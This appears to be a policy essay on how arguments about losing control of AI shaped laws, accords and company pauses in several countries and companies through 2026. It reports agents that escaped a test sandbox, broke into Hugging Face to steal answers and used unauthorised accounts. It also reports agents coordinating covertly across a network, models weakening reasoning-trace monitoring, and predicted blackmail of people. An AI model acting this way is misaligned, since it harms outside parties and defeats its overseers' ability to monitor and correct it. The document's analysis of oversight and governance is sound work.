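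In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The institute kept its research on loss of control and that July launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, although the change had looked like a retreat from existential risk. Ministers probably found crime and national security easier to defend in public. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill.

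The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, from January 2025, describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It notes that some experts consider this implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. Its contributors broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of it. The report gives ministers a fair picture of the dispute, but it recommends no policies, and ministers can cite parts of it in support of almost any position.

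### Brussels puts loss of control on a list

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and think the narrative is already shaping policy decisions. One of their main pieces of evidence is that von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech. A speech is weak evidence of this, though, and the European Union's legislation is better.

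The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, for example in hiring or policing. The Future of Life Institute and other groups urged legislators to cover general-purpose models as well. The final 2024 Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, repeats the Bletchley phrase about issues of control word for word. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

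A code of practice for these models followed in July 2025. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists self-improvement, deception, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible sources of loss of control. Omohundro had described nearly the same tendencies more than 15 years earlier. Bareis and colleagues point out a personal link as well, since Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code.

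Developers who sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. No rule now in force comes much closer to limiting development. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to show compliance with the Act, which binds developers who sell in Europe. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers who break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

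The European Union would have had an AI Act without any of these arguments. The Act's official aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and ChatGPT gave legislators an ordinary reason to cover general-purpose models. But worries about chatbots in schools and offices don't lead anyone to write "resistance to goal modification" into a code, so the arguments probably explain what is on the code's list. The list also counts against Kayser-Bril's view that talk of extinction mainly helped companies escape regulation, because in this case such talk added to their duties.

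### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety, a group devoted to existential risk, helped to draft it, according to Bareis and colleagues. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely before they began training it. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

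Bareis and colleagues object to the bill's concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and report that critics say such proposals distract from present harms. But a rule for a danger that hasn't appeared yet is an if-then commitment with legal force, and developers have to do little more than paperwork if the danger never appears.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use the models. But he said that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

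Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
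- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's threshold of fifty people is far short of extinction, so a legislator could vote for the bill without holding any view on extinction. But the third item comes directly from the debate about loss of control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement in effect writes into law Bostrom's warning about machines that cooperate only while they are weak.

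SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't stop anyone from building or releasing a model. It was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it didn't prevent the withdrawal.

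New York, like California, enacted reporting duties for AI developers but dropped a proposed power to keep dangerous models off the market. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Once it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

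### China's frameworks

Chinese official texts describe loss of control in terms similar to Bostrom's. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The long-term risks it lists include AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a general principle and recommended ways for people to cut off a system in extreme situations.

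Neither version shows where the idea came from. Chinese officials had signed the Bletchley Declaration ten months before the first version, so the idea could have come from there, but Chinese scientists had also been discussing the subject among themselves. Both versions are non-binding guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with the content that systems may provide to the public.

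The frameworks still matter for the American debate, where politicians often assume that Beijing has no interest in the problem. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is narrow and can't be verified, but it does concern loss of control.

### Two presidents and four layers of controls

In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The order covered models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, and models that might evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It relied on the Defense Production Act, a national security law, and did not restrict training. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had become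 more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, so ideas about AI can evidently influence policymakers through sources that policy documents don't cite.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and days later issued one meant to sustain American "dominance" in AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the administration's stated concern was beating China. In June it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This record suggests that existential risk was not central to American policy in 2025, although Bareis and colleagues say that investors close to Vance helped bring it there. They also call Musk's alliance with Trump perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking meeting political power.

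The Trump administration's conduct changed more than its language. In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result works like licensing, although the order disclaims licensing.

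The American government used export controls to hold back a finished model for 19 days, a more severe restraint than any it had previously placed on a frontier developer. The decision appeared to have little to do with Bostrom's or Carlsmith's arguments. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and the government did not use them to limit training. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests cover loss of control.

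Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title's resemblance to that of Bostrom's book is weak evidence of the book's influence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain this in *AISN #83*, and add that he told federal agencies to use the term on the same day. The accord sets out four layers of controls, and Mascellino (2026) describes each in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies added deadlines in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

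| Layer | What the company agrees to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
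| Board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The word "alignment" in the first layer shows the influence of the arguments, because a government worried only about hackers and terrorists would not need to ask whether a model pursues its developer's goals. But the specific dangers that Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside systems, as several had done that summer. The rest resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, possibly because Jay Clayton, who chairs the government task force that agreed the deadlines, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission.

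The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that the measures might one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and does not require a company to stop if the auditors find something alarming. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

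### The bills in Congress

Congress has produced many proposals but no statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that lawmakers had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. On the same day, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

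One bill is almost a direct response to a formal argument. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anyone worried about Bostrom's pi machine would want such a switch, though the theorem of Turner and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would be enough.

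*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original version in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was one of its co-sponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

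Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Of the sponsors of these bills, Schiff refers most clearly to existential risk when giving his reasons. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind". He introduced his bill on 3 December, and the press release carried by Targeted News Service described the most advanced AI development as also the most dangerous. He knew of the argument long before he proposed a licence, so hearing it was not enough to make him act. He also cited recent cases of developers losing control of AI agents.

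The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican co-sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let CAISI set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and demand meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. No other serious federal proposal would limit development itself in this way, and such limits are close to what Amodei means by pacing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

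The outline's sponsors give public reasons for it that are more ordinary than its contents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that hack other companies and to public safety, infrastructure and national security. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants companies to show they have "done their homework". Don Beyer mentions recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of them mentions extinction. They may have chosen reasons that persuade voters, which would fit the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, or these may be their actual reasons.

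The proposals have also changed in whether they would override state laws. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

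The bills will all lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats take control after that, and most of the sponsors are Democrats, so new versions are likely. Trump could still veto them.

The table sets the main acts and proposals side by side.

| Act or proposal | Trace of the arguments | Main stated reason | What it does to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Control and alignment | Catastrophic harm | Nothing |
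| Biden's order, 2023, revoked 2025 | Models that evade control | National security and public safety | Required reports |
| EU AI Act and code, 2024–25 | Power-seeking, resisting changes to goals | Health, safety and rights | Developer judges whether risk is acceptable |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Center for AI Safety helped draft it | Critical harm | Would have barred unreasonably risky releases |
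| SB 53 and RAISE, 2025 | Evading control, deceiving developers | Catastrophic risk | Plans and incident reports |
| China's frameworks, 2024–25 | AI seizing control from humans | Security and development | Guidance only |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | None visible | National security | Withdrew two finished models for 19 days |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Monitoring of alignment | Cyberattack and weapons | Voluntary audits |
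| FRONTIER, proposed | Catastrophic risk | Safety, clear rules and US leadership | Power to block models |
| MONITOR, proposed | Sponsor cites existential threat | Safety of frontier AI | Licence before release |
| SAFE AI, proposed | Human oversight of AI research | Public safety and national security | Power to limit capability growth |

### Who carried the arguments into government

Few legislators read philosophy papers, so other people had to bring the arguments to them. In the United States, much of the money for this came from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, he reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI in the same year it received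 more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Critics said a small, rich network was steering policy towards speculative dangers. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that small rivals couldn't afford to follow. The ties were real and the money bought access, but the effect of that access is harder to show. A fellow in a senator's office may write the senator's questions on AI or spend the year on something else, and nobody has published a comparison of offices with and without fellows.

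The order is a better test of whether the arguments reached government. Writing its clause about models that evade control by deception required knowledge of the literature, which RAND's staff had. The clause lasted less than 15 months because the network had no comparable access to the next president. Christiano's career shows the same gain and loss of influence on a smaller scale. He became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and a year later the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

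Advisers also move from government to industry. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025, now works on strategy at OpenAI. Since joining the company, he has warned, according to Axios, that AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible". Omohundro would have described these actions as acquiring resources. The Action Plan treated AI mainly as a race with China, though it also called for research on controlling AI systems.

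### What companies ask legislators for

Companies whose leaders warn of extinction have often opposed laws based on that warning. In 2022, according to *TIME*, OpenAI lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI should be left to the federal government. In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a federal request for ideas by proposing relief from state laws, citing competition with China.

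Musk supported SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to weaken it, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So a company's warning about AI risk doesn't predict its position very well. OpenAI and Google may have disliked the bill's details, and a national rule would be simpler to follow than fifty state ones. But companies that wanted a national rule could have supported state laws until they had one.

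This is the background to Bores's charge that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. Bores is hardly neutral, since he sponsored the RAISE Act and, when he ran for Congress, became the first target of a political fund called Leading the Future. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

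The record gives Bores a good deal of support on OpenAI and audits. In September 2026 OpenAI signed an accord promising outside auditors, weeks after he had accused it of fighting mandatory audits in several states. Those positions are consistent if OpenAI prefers audits that a company can stop. That preference would be hard to explain if OpenAI's leaders thought audits were an important protection against a catastrophe, unless they believed the state versions would have worked badly. OpenAI answers that it is preparing safeguards no government yet requires, but that doesn't address the difference between voluntary and mandatory audits.

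Anthropic's own lobbying also fell short of its warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the company had been showing to legislators. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 has nearly the same thresholds, but uses them to decide what companies must report, not when the government can act. The draft would also have let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible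 policies".

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made a dangerous release harder to prevent. The word "imminent" is the biggest problem. The machine Bostrom describes would cooperate until it expected to win, so for most of its existence nobody could have shown that it was an imminent risk. A law meant to prevent loss of control would have to let the government act earlier, on evidence about how the model was trained or what it could do.

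Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements that Amodei now wants in any federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider requirement to pace development. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft his company was showing Congress in October.

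## Do incidents move decisions more than arguments do?

Amodei was one of several people who changed position in the second half of 2026. Schiff had heard about the existential threat for years but proposed licensing only in December. The arguments had hardly changed since Carlsmith set out his premises in 2021. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of outside companies.

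Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a known problem on the agenda. The idea comes from John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains his theory, which describes three separate streams in politics: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. A policy has its best chance of adoption when the three come together. A disaster can bring this about by making officials notice a problem, and the policy they then adopt may be much older than the disaster.

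Birkland's *After Disaster* applies the idea of a focusing event to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that interest groups often mobilise afterwards, some to widen the issue and others to contain it.

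This could apply to AI in two ways. Incidents might change decisions while arguments make little difference, so companies and governments would have reacted to incidents the same way if Bostrom had never written about AI. Or people might need arguments to decide what an incident means. An agent that hacks a company could be a sign of a badly secured test or an early case of loss of control, and people can't tell which from the hack alone.

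If only incidents influence decisions, we would expect developers to do little before one happens, people to cite it when they explain their decisions, and the remedies to address the harm it caused. If people rely on arguments, we would expect them to also propose remedies for dangers the incident didn't involve, and people with different prior views to draw different lessons from it.

### Warnings before the breach

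On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This was the first major disclosure of the year, and it involved no accident. Axios says that this and later disclosures built pressure for government intervention, and that the Mythos news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models.

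On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a case for concern based on trends in its models' capabilities. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In one recurring test, a model had to speed up the code for training a small AI. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warned that if such trends continued, AI might eventually design and build its own successors, which could make loss of control more likely.

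Anthropic also argued in the post for having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios describes this as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a warning that its models might soon improve themselves also advertised their abilities.

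In a report published the day before, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. But it shared the worry about self-improvement. Gizmodo quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. Both companies had therefore discussed self-improvement before the breach, although neither had announced a halt to its own training.

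### The July breach

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

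The breach fits Birkland's definition well and also resembles Bostrom's pi machine. The agents gained access to other people's computers because that helped them achieve a narrow goal. But a sceptic of Bostrom could reply that OpenAI had told the agents to attack computer systems and had weakened their safeguards, so they did roughly what the test encouraged, but to computers outside it.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided the test could continue. They may not have understood how far the agents could get. Still, this is some of the best evidence that incidents matter more than arguments. OpenAI's leaders had warned about dangerous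 AI for more than a decade, but the company continued the test despite an internal alert and halted work only after its agents had harmed someone else.

### What OpenAI halted

Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls.

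It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment. Under new procedures, monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The pause was only partial, because smaller training runs and product work continued.

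OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of the breach and partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

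On that account, an if-then commitment written in 2023 did part of what its designers intended. But the threshold can't explain the first restrictions, because OpenAI reached its judgement about Astra on 7 August, after it had begun shutting down risky research work and Altman had spoken of a halt. The threshold better explains the extra restrictions on Astra itself, whose release OpenAI slowed that day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Axios reports that OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September.

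The first restrictions can be explained without any theory of existential risk. Any software company whose product had broken into other businesses would want to shut it down and fix the weaknesses, if only to limit its legal liability. Holding back the largest training run to look for evidence of alignment is harder to explain this way, because a company worried only about security could have gone ahead once it had secured the environment.

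### Different lessons from the same summer

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally connected them to the internet. Yet on 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's halt four days later. OpenAI's breach was more serious, which may explain much of the difference. Staff were also leaving OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if it had not paused.

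People outside the two companies disagreed about the lesson as well. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the breach "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). The lead sponsors of state AI safety laws called the behaviour a "warning shot" and feared that models might go rogue and endanger essential systems (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

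Delangue and the state sponsors drew opposite kinds of conclusion, each supporting a policy they already favoured. This suggests that people interpret incidents through ideas they held before. But those ideas need not be arguments about existential risk, and Delangue's was not. People can also use incidents tactically, just as they can use research.

Legislators had plenty of incidents to draw on. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The White House Accord came in September and listed models that break into outside systems among its concerns.

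### What 1,134 employees asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter.

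SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives their main employers. The staff shares in the table are Andrew Trask's estimates, which appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These estimates are approximate because Trask used slightly later signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers.

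| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, as did Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though the breach happened at OpenAI. If the breach had been the main reason to sign, OpenAI's staff might have been especially keen. The higher rate at Anthropic fits a workforce that was already worried, but it may also reflect the example set by the company's chief executive and several of its other founders.

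The letter doesn't mention the breach. Its main concern is that AI will automate AI research, and that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, not build their successors, so people responding only to the breach would more naturally have asked for secure testing. The organisers may also have started before the disclosure, since a week is a short time to agree a text and collect so many signatures from rival companies. The breach could still have persuaded people to sign.

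The letter says society may need time to "address emerging risks", and Soares criticised this wording for allowing two readings. He suspected that the public would think of models that break out and hack companies, while signatories would think of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Because of that ambiguity, readers also can't tell from a signature whether an incident or an argument persuaded the signatory.

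### The reasons signatories gave

Seventy signatories left public comments by the end of the first day. The counts below come from reading all 70 for three kinds of reason: a specific incident, a general claim that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe or escape control, and competition between companies or countries. Some comments give more than one kind, and roughly half give none.

| Reason | Comments, out of 70 |
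|---|---|
| A specific incident | 1 |
| A general argument about catastrophe or loss of control | About 25 |
| Competition | About 21 |

Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, was the only person to name an incident, calling the breach "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, mentioned the test on which OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat, but only as evidence that models can find and exploit software flaws.

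Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic came closest to a formal argument. She claimed that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans, that its models already surpass humans on many measures, and that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. She concluded that the project was "insane and suicidal". Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, linked to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March, four months before the breach.

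Several others described the speed of progress in their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly increased the company's rate of progress. Max Kaufmann, also at Anthropic, found the pace much faster than he had expected a year earlier, and it scared him. The changes they saw at work are enough to explain their concern, without a public disaster or a philosophical argument.

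The counts are weak evidence of why people signed. Only 6 per cent of the signatories had left a comment by then, and they naturally wrote about automated research because that was the letter's subject. Many may have thought the breach too obvious to mention after a week of news coverage, and OpenAI's staff may have avoided discussing an open investigation. Another reader would probably classify several comments differently, though the number that name an incident would hardly change. One OpenAI signatory did write in a post elsewhere that "recent events" had shown the need to put more resources into alignment.

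### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026) published a longer explanation, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards, and he wanted company frameworks to become widely mandated.

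Most of his reasons are general. One is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. His example is the July breach, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Alignment researchers had discussed the general problem long before the breach.

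Another reason concerns OpenAI's main method of checking its models, which is to monitor the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of these steps, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

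This evidence comes from internal evaluations. It makes Bostrom's old warning about machines that only appear cooperative more pressing, because that warning matters most when people can't check a machine's intentions. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people, but he doesn't name Bostrom, Omohundro or Carlsmith. The essay is therefore compatible with conceptual use of their arguments, but it doesn't document a link.

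He had also been worried for a long time. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people, and he wondered how to alert others. OpenAI kept scaling up its models for three more years, so worry alone was evidently not enough to make the company slow down.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the same month, Amodei (2026) writes that he was convinced to slow the growth of capabilities by the breach at Hugging Face and by how AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. He writes that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to them.

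He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This conclusion follows from the breach only if capabilities keep growing quickly and alignment improves too slowly to compensate. Someone who rejects either premise can treat the breach as just a serious computer security failure. Amodei's response therefore supports the view that people use arguments to interpret incidents. But he had taken the danger seriously for a decade without calling for a slowdown, and he still thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

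Mowshowitz's position changed in a similar way. Before the breach, he opposed forcing developers to slow down because he thought it was too early and the tools for doing it were poor. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe alignment problems. Both men already believed that AI could be catastrophic, so the breach seems to have changed their views on when to act more than their views on the dangers.

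### Old proposals and a faster-moving technology

Developers had known about proposals like these for years. The 2023 open letter had already asked all leading developers to pause together and verifiably. *Coordinated Pausing*, published the same year by the research organisation GovAI, proposed making pauses depend on test results. If a model showed dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. The first developer would resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

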